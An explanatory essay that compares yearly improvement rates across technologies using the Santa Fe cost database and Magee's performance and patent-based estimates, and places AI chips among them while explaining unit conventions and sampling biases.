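# Rates of technological improvement across technologies, and where AI's inputs fall among them

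## What is an improvement rate, and how can different technologies be compared?

An improvement rate is the percentage by which a technology gets cheaper or better in a year. Interest in these rates goes back to the 1960s, when Gordon Moore, who later led the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling at regular intervals. Researchers have since put together cost and performance records for dozens of other products, from milk and beer to hard disks and DNA sequencing. Many of these products improve by a roughly constant percentage each year, but that percentage varies enormously between products.

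People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) from this history have to choose a reference class, the group of past cases they base the forecast on. AI runs on chips, which suggests computing hardware, but it also needs a great deal of electricity, and coal, which is burned to generate electricity, costs about what it did in 1890 after adjusting for inflation.

The coal comparison comes from Farmer and Lafond (2015), *How predictable is technological progress?*, whose data also show how widely improvement rates differ between technologies. If a technology got cheaper as fast as the transistor did, a dollar would buy about 150 times as much of it after ten years. At the pace of solar panels it would buy 2.7 times as much, and at the pace of American milk 1.2 times as much.

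Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, found that beer and offshore gas pipelines improve exponentially, as computing does, but more slowly. They disagree with Bill Gates, who warned that people had been "spoiled and deeply confused by the IT model" because exponential improvement is rare. If they are right, exponential improvement does little to distinguish computing from other technologies, and forecasters need to compare the rates themselves. This is difficult because published rates often measure different things.

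### Cost, performance and the two laws

The simplest measure to track is unit cost, the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit of what the technology provides, such as a transistor or a watt of solar capacity. Nagy and colleagues chose it because it is available for very different products. They concede that no single number fully describes a technology, since one car may be faster and another cheaper.

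The alternative is a performance metric. *A functional approach for studying technological progress* (Koh and Magee, 2008) uses the ratio of an output people want to something they must give up for it, such as watt-hours of stored energy per kilogram, litre or dollar of battery. When the denominator is money, the two approaches are equivalent. Computation per dollar, which the AI literature calls price-performance, is the reciprocal of the cost of a unit of computation.

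A technology can improve quickly and still perform worse than one that improves slowly. In Koh and Magee's series, the energy that capacitors store per kilogram grew by 14.8% a year, against 2.8% for batteries, but capacitors still ended up storing only about a hundredth as much per kilogram as the best batteries.

Researchers also need a rule for how cost moves. Under the generalised Moore's law, cost changes exponentially with time, at a pace particular to each technology:

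*cost = B × e^(−mt)*

Here *t* is time in years, *B* is the starting cost, and *e* is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. The log rate, *m*, is the amount by which the natural logarithm of cost falls each year, so a graph of log cost against time is a straight line sloping down. For a performance metric, the sign flips and the line rises.

Theodore Wright, writing about aeroplanes in 1936, tied cost to production instead:

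*cost = B × x^(−w)*

In this formula, *x* is cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, and *B* is the cost of the first unit. Cost falls by the same percentage with every doubling of *x*. That percentage, called the learning rate, equals 1 − 2^(−w). *Learning Curves and Technology Assessment* (McDonald and Schrattenholzer, 2002) gives the example of *w* = 0.32. Since 2^(−0.32) is 0.80, each doubling leaves cost at 80% of its earlier level, and the learning rate is 20%. Some authors instead report the 80%, called the progress ratio, and the two figures are easy to confuse.

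A learning rate is the percentage fall in cost per doubling of cumulative production, rather than per year. With a learning rate of 20%, cost falls by 20% a year if cumulative production doubles every year, and by about 2% a year if doubling takes a decade.

Real data fluctuate, so *m* has to be estimated by some kind of averaging. Nagy and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the data. Farmer and Lafond averaged the yearly changes in log cost. The changes in between cancel, so that average depends only on the first and last observations and the number of years between them. With either method, the estimate depends on the period chosen. Farmer and Lafond put the cost of a watt of solar capacity at about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars, which gives a log rate of 0.14. Starting from 1980 instead gives about 0.10.

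### One trend, several numbers

Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, expresses its estimate of improvement in AI chips in several ways. Since 2023, their performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year, which is equivalent to 49% a year, 0.17 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year, or a doubling every 1.7 years. All of these correspond to a log rate of 0.40. The same estimate also means that the cost of a given amount of computation fell by 33% a year.

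Farmer and Lafond found a log rate of 0.50 for the transistor. At that rate, a dollar buys e^0.50 = 1.65 times as much after one year, a rise of 65%. The same quantity costs 1/1.65 = 0.61 of what it did, a fall of 39%. The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, divided by 0.50, or 1.4 years. A reader who saw 39% in one article and 65% in another could easily think they described two technologies, one improving much faster than the other.

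| Log rate | Yearly fall in cost | Yearly rise in output per dollar | Times per year | Time to double output per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.02 | 35 years |
| 0.05 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 1.05 | 14 years |
| 0.10 | 9.5% | 10.5% | 1.11 | 6.9 years |
| 0.20 | 18% | 22% | 1.22 | 3.5 years |
| 0.40 | 33% | 49% | 1.49 | 1.7 years |
| 0.50 | 39% | 65% | 1.65 | 1.4 years |
| 0.69 | 50% | 100% | 2 | 1 year |
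| 1.10 | 67% | 200% | 3 | 7.6 months |
| 2.30 | 90% | 900% | 10 | 3.6 months |

To turn orders of magnitude a year into a log rate, multiply by 2.30.

The columns nearly agree up to about 0.10, so mixing them causes little error. They diverge at faster rates. Percentage falls in cost cluster just below 100%, so falls of 90% and 95% look similar even though the first is a tenfold improvement and the second is twentyfold.

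Authors also use percentages for two different kinds of rate. Farmer and Lafond describe Moore's two-year doubling as an annual rate of about 40%, which is ordinary growth and equivalent to a log rate of 0.35. In *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, Basnet and Magee (2016) define the annual rate as the slope of the logarithm of performance against time, and they report a range of 3 to 65% a year. Their 65% is therefore a log rate of 0.65, equivalent to ordinary growth of 92% a year. This convention matters for nearly any comparison because Christopher Magee's group at MIT has published much of the evidence on technologies outside computing.

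Log rates can also be added, unlike percentages. If in one year better hardware doubles what a dollar buys and better software triples it, the combined gain is sixfold, and the log rates of 0.69 and 1.10 sum to 1.79, the natural log of 6.

### Does the unit stay the same?

Converting everything to log rates makes the arithmetic consistent, but the quantities being measured may still not be comparable, which Farmer and Lafond see as a problem throughout the field. Electricity is their favourable case. A kilowatt-hour does the same work whenever someone buys it, so the costs of coal, nuclear and solar power are roughly comparable over decades. Even there, the cost of making power cleaner and safer has affected the price of coal and nuclear electricity, and a price per kilowatt-hour doesn't account for solar power's intermittency.

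Farmer and Lafond's cost data presumably understate how fast television sets improved. The cost of a black-and-white set fell at a log rate of 0.07, but the sets were also getting better. Farmer and Lafond kept such series because dropping every doubtful one would have left them little data, and their basic results held when they removed some. That check supports their forecasting method, but it is less help in estimating how fast televisions improved.

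The problem is worse for computers. *Deconstructing the Computer* (National Academies, 2005) notes that counting machines is nearly useless as a measure of computer output, because each machine does so much more than its predecessors. A query to an AI model seems more like a television set than a kilowatt-hour, since the model answering it is rarely the same one as a year earlier.

*Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (Nordhaus, 1996) compared a conventional price index for lighting with an index of the price of light itself. Nordhaus chose lighting because illumination is the same service in any century. The conventional index overstated price growth since the start of the nineteenth century by a factor of 900 to 1,600. Over roughly 190 years, that is an error of less than 0.04 a year in log terms, small enough to miss in any one decade.

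Magee's group tries to deal with this by studying technology domains, each of which is the set of artefacts that fulfil one function using one body of knowledge. This helps, but researchers still have to choose a metric. For long-distance power transmission, Koh and Magee found that power carried multiplied by distance grew by 13.2% a year, while the same quantity divided by the cost of building the line grew by 4.3% a year. They think the gap is real, because higher voltages and longer lines cost more to build, but they rate their cost estimates as unreliable.

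Similarly, the learning rates for wind power that McDonald and Schrattenholzer collected run from 4% to 17% per kilowatt of capacity and from 18% to 32% per kilowatt-hour of electricity. The rates per kilowatt-hour are higher partly because engineers designed turbines to run in lighter winds, so each kilowatt of capacity came to yield more electricity.

A constant unit can also fail to match how a technology is used. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) covers graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work, and counts their calculations at a fixed 32-bit precision. This keeps the series consistent, but modern AI training typically uses less precise, faster arithmetic, so AI developers may get more computation per dollar than the chart shows.

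### The best product or the average one?

The other big choice is which products go into the series. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) defines the long-term rate using only products that were at least as good as everything before them. Koh and Magee likewise take the highest value in each period. They do this because a single product line often levels off while a successor takes over the record, as lithium batteries did from lead-acid. A series that followed only lead-acid would understate the rate for batteries as a whole.

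Records measure what engineers can build, which may be ahead of what buyers purchase. Epoch AI's figure of 49% a year for AI chips is an average weighted by spending, so it changes with what buyers choose. Epoch AI found growth of only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then about a doubling each year as spending shifted to Blackwell, a newer generation of Nvidia chips. At the end of 2025, the average dollar bought less than half the computation it would have bought in Google's most cost-effective chip. Some of that gap is an artefact of pricing, since Epoch AI prices Google's chips at roughly what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's prices include Nvidia's profit.

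A record series can rise more slowly than the full set of products. In an older study of 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021, Epoch AI found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years across all of them (a log rate of 0.28) and every 2.95 years among the best of each month (0.23). Among the processors that AI researchers actually used, it doubled every 2.07 years (0.33). Epoch AI suspected that laboratories had moved towards better processors over time, and the difference from the full set was not statistically significant. Selection also affects the learning rate for Danish wind turbines, which is 8% for all turbines and 4% for only the larger ones.

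Prices add another distortion because they can diverge from costs for years. McDonald and Schrattenholzer discuss data on combined-cycle gas power plants that give a learning rate of −11% for 1981 to 1991 and 26% for 1991 to 1997, while a single line fitted to the whole period gives 5.4%. A few sellers may have kept prices high in the 1980s and then lost market power. If so, neither the −11% nor the 26% is a good measure of how fast the engineering improved.

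Adjusting for inflation also changes the measured rate. Epoch AI's estimate of 49% a year for AI chips is in constant dollars, and it would be 45% without the adjustment, a difference of about 0.03 in log terms. That is small for AI chips, but it is more than the entire improvement rate that Farmer and Lafond measured for milk, aluminium or electric cookers, each about 0.02 a year.

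## What does the Santa Fe cost database show?

Farmer and Lafond took most of their cost records from the Performance Curve Database, which Béla Nagy and his colleagues built at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico. Nagy and his colleagues wanted to compare six formulas for how costs fall, including the generalised Moore's law and Wright's law. One product's record is usually too short and noisy to show which formula fits best, so they collected as many records as they could.

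Each record in the Santa Fe database had to keep the same functional unit throughout, give both the price or cost per unit and the quantity produced, and run for at least 10 years without a gap. The database includes whatever records meeting these conditions could be found in research articles, government reports and market research. By 2013 it covered 62 technologies, with records of 10 to 39 years, sorted into chemicals, hardware, energy and everything else.

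These rules favour commodities, because a pound of ammonia in 1970 is the same thing as a pound in 1955, while many manufactured goods change what they do every few years. Even the transistor fits the rules only loosely, since Nagy and colleagues concede that one in a modern chip may perform quite differently from the separate component of earlier decades.

Farmer and Lafond then made their own selection, trying to keep the longer or better record where the database had two for one technology. They added solar module prices from market research firms, nuclear costs from two published studies, and the cost of sequencing a human-size genome. This gave them 66 technologies, not all of which would have met the 2013 rules. DNA sequencing has no production data, and five of the series cover only eight or nine years.

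### Which technologies count as improving?

Farmer and Lafond wanted to forecast technologies that were getting cheaper, so they used a one-sided t-test at the 10% level to check whether each technology's average yearly fall in log cost was distinguishable from zero. The fall was statistically significant for 53 of the 66 technologies.

A technology can fail this test while getting cheaper at a respectable pace, because the result depends on the size of the yearly swings and the length of the record as well as the average fall. The cost of Brazilian ethanol fell at a log rate of 0.05 a year over 25 years, but it failed because its volatility (the standard deviation of the yearly changes) was 0.22. Sodium passed with a rate of only 0.01 over 16 years, because its volatility was 0.02. Of the 13 technologies that failed, only crude oil and nuclear electricity were clearly getting more expensive.

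| Sector | Series | Passed the test | Range of log rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genomics | 1 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Hardware | 4 | 4 | 0.36 to 0.58 |
| Chemicals | 43 | 39 | 0.00 to 0.12 |
| Energy | 10 | 4 | −0.13 to 0.10 |
| Consumer goods | 4 | 3 | 0.01 to 0.08 |
| Food | 4 | 2 | 0.01 to 0.03 |

Positive rates mean falling costs. The next table lists individual technologies. Its units come from Baselight's *Cost Of Different Technologies (Farmer & Lafond (2016), 2023b)*, a repost of the data that gives the unit for every series.

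| Technology | Unit | Years of data | Log rate | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 2013 dollars per human-size genome | 13 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Hard disks | 2005 dollars per megabyte | 20 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Transistors | 2005 dollars | 38 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| DRAM (computer memory chips) | 2005 dollars per thousand bits | 37 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Laser diodes | Yen | 13 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Polyester fibre | 1966 dollars per pound | 13 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
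| Solar modules | 2013 dollars per watt of capacity | 34 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| US cars | Gallons per mile | 21 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Danish wind turbines | Kroner per kilowatt of capacity | 20 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Crude oil | 1958 dollars | 23 | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| Nuclear electricity | 2004 dollars per watt of capacity | 20 | −0.13 | 0.22 |

### The gap between fast and slow

Five series improve at 0.36 a year or faster, and none of the other 61 exceeds 0.12. The five fast series average 0.55 and the others average 0.05. After ten years at the rate of laser diodes, a dollar buys about 37 times as much, compared with 3.3 times as much at the rate of polyester fibre.

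All four hardware series and the one genomics series are in the fast group, while every chemical, fuel, food and household appliance is in the slow group. Epoch AI's estimate of 0.40 for AI chips would put them in the fast group too, between laser diodes and DRAM.

The size of the gap is uncertain. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) re-estimated the rates for 51 of the 53 improving technologies, leaving out DNA sequencing because it had no production data. The rates for transistors, DRAM and hard disks hardly changed. The rate for laser diodes fell from 0.36 to 0.29 on a record one year shorter. If the missing year came at one end of the record, laser diodes must have become about two-thirds cheaper in that year alone. The rate for solar modules rose to 0.12 on a longer record. With these estimates, the gap narrows to between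 0.12 and 0.29, but still no technology falls inside it.

DNA sequencing has the fastest rate, but also the least certain. Its 12 yearly changes have a volatility of 0.83, so the standard error of their average is about 0.24, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 1.4. That calculation treats the yearly changes as independent, and the interval would be wider because Farmer and Lafond found that good and bad years tend to cluster. The record covers only 2001 to 2013, so the rate may not hold for later years.

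Five fast series are a small basis for any theory of what makes a technology improve quickly, and they aren't all independent. Transistors and DRAM are both products of chip-making. Farmer and Lafond argue that hard disks are a separate case because their performance depends on physical factors unrelated to transistor density, though they add that disks and transistors are linked because computing needs mass storage.

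Solar modules are semiconductor devices, like transistors, but they improve at about a fifth of the transistor's rate, so silicon alone can't explain why transistors improve so fast. A better guess may be that the fast-improving technologies all store, process, transmit or read information, which can be done with less and less material, while a solar module has to cover enough area to catch sunlight. The database is too small to test this. It has no series for batteries, lighting, displays or telecommunications, some of which could fall in the gap between the fast and slow technologies.

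### Faster technologies are less steady

Volatility rises with the rate of improvement. Farmer and Lafond fitted a straight line across the 53 improving technologies, in which volatility is about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the log rate of improvement. The line accounts for 87% of the variation. They knew of no prior reason to expect this pattern. They suggest that investors in technology may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that faster improvement may amplify fluctuations.

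The straight line probably makes the relationship look tighter than it is. Of the 53 technologies, 48 have rates of 0.12 or below, so the five faster ones largely determine the slope. A fit on logarithmic scales, which gives the slow technologies more weight, accounts for 73% of the variation.

Fast-improving technologies can still be more dependable for a buyer if their yearly swings are small relative to the trend. The average yearly fall in transistor costs is twice their volatility, so if yearly changes follow a normal distribution, transistor costs should rise in only about one year in fifty. Under the same assumption, solar module prices should rise in about one year in four. A few years of rising solar prices are therefore weak evidence that the trend has ended, whereas a single year of rising transistor costs would be surprising.

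### Who got into the sample

Nagy and colleagues say they chose technologies based on the availability of data. They acknowledge that their records almost certainly contain significant errors, but argue that with many independent datasets, any biases should be random rather than systematic.

That argument is weak for this set because the datasets aren't very independent. Chemicals make up 43 of Farmer and Lafond's 66 series and 39 of the 53 that passed the test. The chemical records stop abruptly because they come from a book the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. All 43 have prices in 1958 or 1966 dollars. They mostly describe one industry in one period, the postwar expansion, and they stop just before the 1973 oil shock raised the cost of raw materials for many of these products. If that period was unusually good for chemical makers, about two-thirds of the set shares the same bias.

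Some products also appear twice, although Farmer and Lafond tried to remove overlaps. Low-density polyethylene, aluminium and magnesium each have two series. One magnesium series covers 40 years, falls at 0.04 a year and passes the test. The other covers 19 years, shows no improvement and fails. Differences in period or grade may explain the conflicting results.

Most of the records are short as well as old. Their median length is 16 years, and only eight of the 66 series run for more than 30. A 16-year record can cover a technology's period of fastest improvement and miss the slower decades before and after. The transistor and DRAM records are among the eight long ones, so their rates are more trustworthy than those for laser diodes or DNA sequencing.

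Lafond and colleagues also note that the database draws on experience curves already in the literature, which they conclude limits how far their results apply to other technologies. This probably biases the measured rates of improvement upwards, since analysts are more likely to draw an experience curve for a product that is getting cheaper than for one that isn't.

The average rate of improvement depends heavily on which products are included. Farmer and Lafond mention that they and other collaborators examined more than a hundred minerals, and that no mineral's price changed by as much as a factor of ten in a century, which corresponds to a log rate below 0.023. The 66 technologies include crude oil but not these minerals. Adding a hundred series with no trend would lower the average rate from 0.087 to 0.035. Nobody has a rule for how many minerals, chemicals or types of computer chip a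 fair sample of technologies should contain, so the average has little meaning by itself. For the same reason, although five of the 66 technologies are fast, a forecaster shouldn't conclude that a new technology has a one-in-thirteen chance of improving as fast as a laser diode.

Leaving out the chemicals also raises the mean rate from 0.087 to 0.14, because the five fast technologies make up a larger share of the remaining 23 series. The median falls from 0.06 to 0.04. A "typical" rate quoted from this database is therefore ambiguous unless the writer states whether it is a mean or a median and whether it includes the chemicals.

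Farmer and Lafond checked that their results held without some of the series by discarding about half of the 53 technologies at random and repeating this 10,000 times. This check can show whether a few odd series are driving a result, but it can't detect a bias that runs through the whole set, because every random half is still mostly chemicals.

### What dropping the 13 does

Leaving out the technologies that failed the test raises the average log rate from 0.087 to 0.108 and the median from 0.06 to 0.07. This is reasonable for Farmer and Lafond, who were studying how to forecast improving technologies. But it is a mistake to use the remaining 53 technologies as a reference class for one whose future is unknown, because nobody can tell in advance that it will improve.

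The effect is largest in energy, where six of the ten series failed: ethanol, combined-cycle gas plants, onshore gas pipelines, motor gasoline, crude oil and nuclear electricity. The four that passed, which are solar modules, concentrating solar, geothermal and wind, average 0.065, while all ten average 0.023. Using only the 53 to compare computing with energy therefore compares computing with renewable energy alone, and makes energy appear to improve almost three times as fast as it does across all ten series. Coal, the fuel whose price Farmer and Lafond found to have no long-term trend, isn't among the 66.

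### What the units hide

Several series that look like costs measure something else. The milk series counts head of cattle per million pounds of milk, so its rate of 0.02 reflects rising yields per cow rather than a falling price. The corn series is in acres per thousand bushels. Lafond and colleagues kept the milk and car series and say that leaving them out would not severely affect their main results, but those results concern forecasting, not farming or transport.

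Cars are the only vehicles in the set, even though Wright's law began with aeroplanes. The car series measures fuel used per mile. At its log rate of 0.08, American cars would have cut their fuel use per mile to about a fifth over 20 years, which they have not done in any 20-year period. Either the unit in the listing is wrong or the series has some other problem, so the 0.08 is poor evidence about how fast transport improves.

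The listed unit for nuclear power is dollars per watt, which is the cost of building a plant rather than the cost of its electricity. A log rate of −0.13 over 19 years means that construction became about twelve times as expensive. Farmer and Lafond say elsewhere in the same paper that the cost of nuclear electricity generally rose by a factor of two or three, so treating −0.13 as the trend in its price would greatly exaggerate the rise.

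The wind series, by contrast, understates improvement because it measures kroner per kilowatt of capacity, which misses the gains from turbines that produce more electricity per kilowatt. The listing gives no price year for wind turbines, laser diodes or gas pipelines, so it is unclear whether those series are adjusted for inflation. If the wind series is in current kroner, even 4% inflation a year would hide as much improvement as the series records.

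It is also unclear how many of the series record costs rather than prices. Farmer and Lafond describe most of their data as costs and a few as prices, but Lafond and colleagues, using nearly the same data, say that unit costs are often unavailable and that prices are used instead. Changes in sellers' margins may therefore distort more of the improvement rates than Farmer and Lafond suggest.

None of these problems is nearly large enough to close the gap between the fast and slow groups. An error of 0.04 a year doubles the rate for Danish wind turbines, but the doubled rate is still far below that of laser diodes. The errors matter much more for comparisons within the slow group, such as whether chemicals improve faster than energy or food.

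### Is the database still in use?

Lafond and colleagues were still directing readers to the Santa Fe Institute's site in September 2017. It is unclear whether anyone has maintained it since.

Our World in Data's *The cost of 66 different technologies over time* offers the series as a download, with an archived version from July 2026. The download is a copy of Farmer and Lafond's data. Our World in Data last revised it in December 2023, but the observations still run only from 1929 to 2013, so they don't cover the chips that run today's AI systems. The tables that Baselight lists have only a year column and 66 cost columns. Researchers can use them to study how costs changed over time, but would need production figures from elsewhere to test Wright's law.

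The database may have no successor with the same range. The newer *Clean Technology Cost Projections* (Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 110 studies, but it covers only clean energy technologies such as solar, wind, batteries and hydrogen. It also compiles projections of future costs, which are useful for planning an energy system but can't extend the historical record, because each projection is already based on an assumption about how fast the technology will improve.

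## What do Magee and colleagues' performance and patent estimates show?

Christopher Magee's group at MIT has measured many of the technologies missing from the Santa Fe database, including batteries, lighting and telecommunications. The group mostly tracks performance rather than cost. It has also used patents to estimate improvement rates for nearly all other technologies, most of which nobody has measured. The measured rates are good evidence that information technologies improve faster than energy technologies. The patent estimates are much less reliable, especially for software, where they are highest.

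### The measured rates

Koh and Magee started this work by sorting technologies according to whether they store, transport or transform something, and whether that thing is information or energy. A hard disk stores information, for example, and a battery stores energy. They found that energy technologies improved more slowly than information technologies.

*Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2016) extended the approach to 28 technology domains. In every domain, a straight line through the logarithm of performance over time accounted for more than 70% of the variation. Performance followed time more consistently than it followed the number of patents, which fit very poorly in nine domains.

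Triulzi and Magee (2020) published the underlying records in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* and added two domains, permanent magnets and hybrid corn. The table shows 16 of the original 28 domains.

| Domain | What the researchers measured | Years of data | Log rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical data transmission | Bandwidth times distance, per dollar | 1988–2002 | 0.65 |
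| Wireless data transmission | Data per second | 1970–2009 | 0.50 |
| MRI scanners | Resolution per second, per dollar | 1980–2006 | 0.48 |
| Memory chips | Transistors per chip | 1959–2007 | 0.43 |
| Processor chips | Transistors per chip | 1972–2006 | 0.36 |
| Computers | Calculations per second | 1943–2007 | 0.33 |
| Hard disks | Megabits per cubic centimetre | 1970–2003 | 0.32 |
| Genome sequencing | Base pairs per dollar | 1970–2004 | 0.29 |
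| Electric power lines | Power times distance | 1889–1983 | 0.15 |
| Fuel cells | Kilowatts per dollar | 1970–1996 | 0.14 |
| Passenger aircraft | Passengers times speed | 1926–1975 | 0.12 |
| Solar panels | Watts per dollar | 1968–2009 | 0.10 |
| Wind turbines | Watts per dollar | 1970–2011 | 0.09 |
| Batteries | Watt-hours per kilogram | 1970–2004 | 0.07 |
| Combustion engines | Watts per kilogram | 1896–2002 | 0.06 |
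| Electric motors | Watts per kilogram | 1881–1993 | 0.03 |

The eight domains that store, send or process information improved at an average rate of 0.38, and the nine energy domains at 0.10. The two groups' rates barely overlap. The slowest information domain, sending data over electrical cables, improved at 0.14, about the same as power lines, the fastest energy domain. Passenger aircraft are the only vehicles in the set.

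Eleven of Magee's 28 domains, including aircraft, fuel cells, camera sensors and hard disks, fall in the gap between 0.12 and 0.36 that separates slow from fast technologies in the Santa Fe data. That gap therefore probably arose by chance from which products people had collected data on. The 28 domains still have a smaller gap, between 0.16 and 0.24.

The two collections agree well when they measure the same technology in similar ways. Solar panels improve at about 0.10 in both, and memory chips improve at 0.43 in Magee and colleagues' data and 0.45 in the Santa Fe data. Hard disks improve at 0.32 per unit of volume, compared with 0.58 per dollar. Genome sequencing improves at 0.29 up to 2004, compared with 0.84 between 2001 and 2013, which suggests that the fast progress of those years was unusual.

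The estimated rate for batteries also depends on the period covered. The rate of 7% a year is well above Koh and Magee's 2.8% for the same measure, most likely because their record starts earlier.

Some of the metrics and data are weak. The rate of 0.33 for computers is for calculations per second, not adjusted for cost, so it doesn't measure price-performance. LED lighting has a rate of 0.36 and incandescent lighting 0.05, but the LED series measures light per lamp and the incandescent series measures light per dollar. Some of the difference could come from manufacturers making larger LED lamps. The aircraft series ends in 1975, so it doesn't cover the past 50 years of aviation. Fuel cells and 3D printing have only five observations each.

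### Why would energy technologies be slower?

Basnet and Magee attribute the differences between domains to two design features, one of which is how much the components interact. When changing one part disturbs many others, fewer of the new ideas that engineers try will work.

They draw on the engineer Daniel Whitney, who argued that products that carry power can't be split into independent modules as easily as chips can. A power system transfers energy efficiently only if the sending and receiving parts match, so engineers can't redesign one without the other. Designers also have to give each part several functions to keep the product from becoming too big, and they spend more time than chip designers on side effects, such as the corrosion of battery electrodes.

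The other feature is scaling, meaning how strongly performance responds to a change in size. For example, doubling the size of a blast furnace cuts its cost by about 40%. The stronger the response, the faster the same flow of ideas should improve performance.

This is a plausible explanation of the gap between information and energy, but Basnet and Magee already knew the measured rates when they built their model. They call for independent tests of the model's other predictions.

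### From 30 measured domains to 1,757 estimates

According to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*, the 30 measured domains cover less than 15% of US patents, and fields such as software and clinical medicine have hardly any long performance records. Magee's group hoped to fill these gaps using patents, which exist for nearly every technology.

In *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, Benson and Magee (2015) compared ten features of the patents in each of the 28 domains with the measured rates. The number of patents had no statistically significant relationship with the rate. Processor chips had about 149,000 patents and MRI scanners fewer than 1,800, yet MRI scanners improved faster. The best predictor was the average number of citations a domain's patents received from later patents in their first three years. Combined with the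 average publication date, it accounted for 64% of the variation in rates. Benson and Magee warn that citations don't cause faster improvement, and they think both result from important inventions and quick use of new knowledge.

In *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data* (2020), Triulzi, Alstott and Magee replaced citation counts with centrality, a measure of how much of the flow of inventions passes through a patent. Singh and colleagues then applied this measure to the whole US patent system.

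They first sorted patents into domains. US patents carried both a US class and an international class, and the overlap between two classes often matches a single technology well. For example, the patents in both US class 409 and international class B23C correspond to milling machines. Benson and Magee had used overlaps to define their 28 domains, and between 67% and 97% of the patents in each set were relevant. Singh and colleagues automated the sorting and obtained 1,757 domains containing 97% of US patents granted between 1976 and mid-2015.

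The researchers next measured each patent's centrality, which is high if many earlier patents lead to it through chains of citations and many later ones descend from it. Raw counts would favour some years over others, so they compared each patent's count with its counts in 1,000 randomised versions of the citation network, then ranked it against patents filed in the same year, giving a value between 0 and 1. They scored each patent by the average centrality of the patents it cites, so they can score a new patent before anyone cites it. A domain's score is the average of its patents' scores.

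The final step is a regression of the logarithm of the 30 measured rates on centrality. The figures that Triulzi and Magee published give approximately:

*ln(log rate) = −5.0 + 6.2 × centrality*

Because the left side is a logarithm, each extra 0.1 of centrality multiplies the estimated rate by about 1.85. The published estimates are about a fifth higher than this line, presumably to correct for a bias from converting logarithms back into rates. For combustion engines, with a centrality of 0.444, the line gives 0.106, and adding a fifth gives 0.127, close to the published estimate of 0.124.

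The researchers tested patent measures by repeatedly fitting the regression to a random half of the 30 domains and predicting the rates of the other half. They chose centrality because it predicted the rates more reliably than the other measures. Across all 30 domains, centrality accounts for 64% of the variation, the same share as Benson and Magee's earlier formula. Some of the remaining variation comes from errors in the measured rates, and Benson and Magee estimated that even a perfect theory would account for only 80 to 84%.

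### What the estimates look like

Singh and colleagues estimate that technology domains improve by 19% a year on average, but ITIF (2020), a Washington think tank, noted that more than 60% of domains are below 12.5%, and the researchers put 82.7% below 25%. Only 201 domains, about one in nine, exceed their figure of 36.5% a year for integrated circuits, and most of those 201 are in software and telecommunications. The slowest domain is mechanical skin treatment for removing hair and wrinkles, at 1.9%.

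Among the more familiar technologies, semiconductors have an estimated rate of 42.6%, combustion engines 14.0%, electric motors 8.8% and oil drilling 6.5%. The semiconductor estimate is close to the measured rates for chips, but the estimates for engines and motors are about two and a half to three times the measured rates in the table above. The measured rates are therefore better for comparing computing with engines. By those rates, processor chips improve about six times as fast as engines, compared with only about three times by the estimates.

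All these percentages are log rates, because the researchers fitted the regression to measured log rates. The difference between log rates and ordinary growth rates matters most for the fastest domains. The highest rate in the 2020 preprint is 228.8%, for software that manages networks and client-server applications. This log rate means that performance multiplies by 9.9 each year, whereas ordinary growth of 228.8% would multiply it by 3.3.

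MIT News calls the rates percentages per year, which leaves unclear whether they are log rates or ordinary growth rates. It also gives two figures for the integrated circuit benchmark, 36.5% in a chart and 42% in a quotation from Magee. A log rate of 0.365 equals 44% ordinary growth, so the two figures may be roughly the same benchmark in different conventions.

### How accurate are the estimates?

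Triulzi and Magee's data show how well the regression reproduces the measured rates it was built from:

| Domain | Centrality | Measured log rate | Estimated log rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 0.782 | 0.330 | 1.020 |
| 3D printing | 0.675 | 0.376 | 0.516 |
| Processor chips | 0.648 | 0.363 | 0.436 |
| Optical data transmission | 0.624 | 0.651 | 0.375 |
| Genome sequencing | 0.445 | 0.293 | 0.124 |
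| Combustion engines | 0.444 | 0.057 | 0.124 |
| Electric motors | 0.365 | 0.031 | 0.077 |
| Passenger aircraft | 0.321 | 0.122 | 0.059 |
| Hybrid corn | 0.286 | 0.012 | 0.048 |

The estimate is wrong by more than a factor of two for nine of the 30 domains. Genome sequencing and combustion engines have almost the same centrality and therefore almost the same estimate, although genome sequencing improved five times as fast. The estimates are too high for all seven of the slowest domains and too low for the three fastest. Any regression pulls its estimates towards the average, so this pattern is expected, but it makes an estimate a poor substitute for a measured rate where one exists.

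For a new domain with average centrality, a 95% prediction interval based on these 30 points runs from about a third of the central estimate to about 3.5 times it. An estimate of 10% a year could therefore describe a technology that hardly improves or one that improves about as fast as chips. Averages over many domains should be more accurate if the 30 measured domains are typical, but they may not be, because the researchers chose domains that had long records.

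### The software estimates are extrapolations

The highest estimates are the least trustworthy because they fall outside the range of the data used to fit the regression. The fastest rate the group measured was 65%, for optical data transmission, while the 20 highest estimates are all at least 142.1%. An estimate of 228.8% requires a centrality of about 0.9, well above that of any measured domain. Only one of the 30 measured domains, computers, has a centrality above 0.675, and the regression overestimates its rate by a factor of three.

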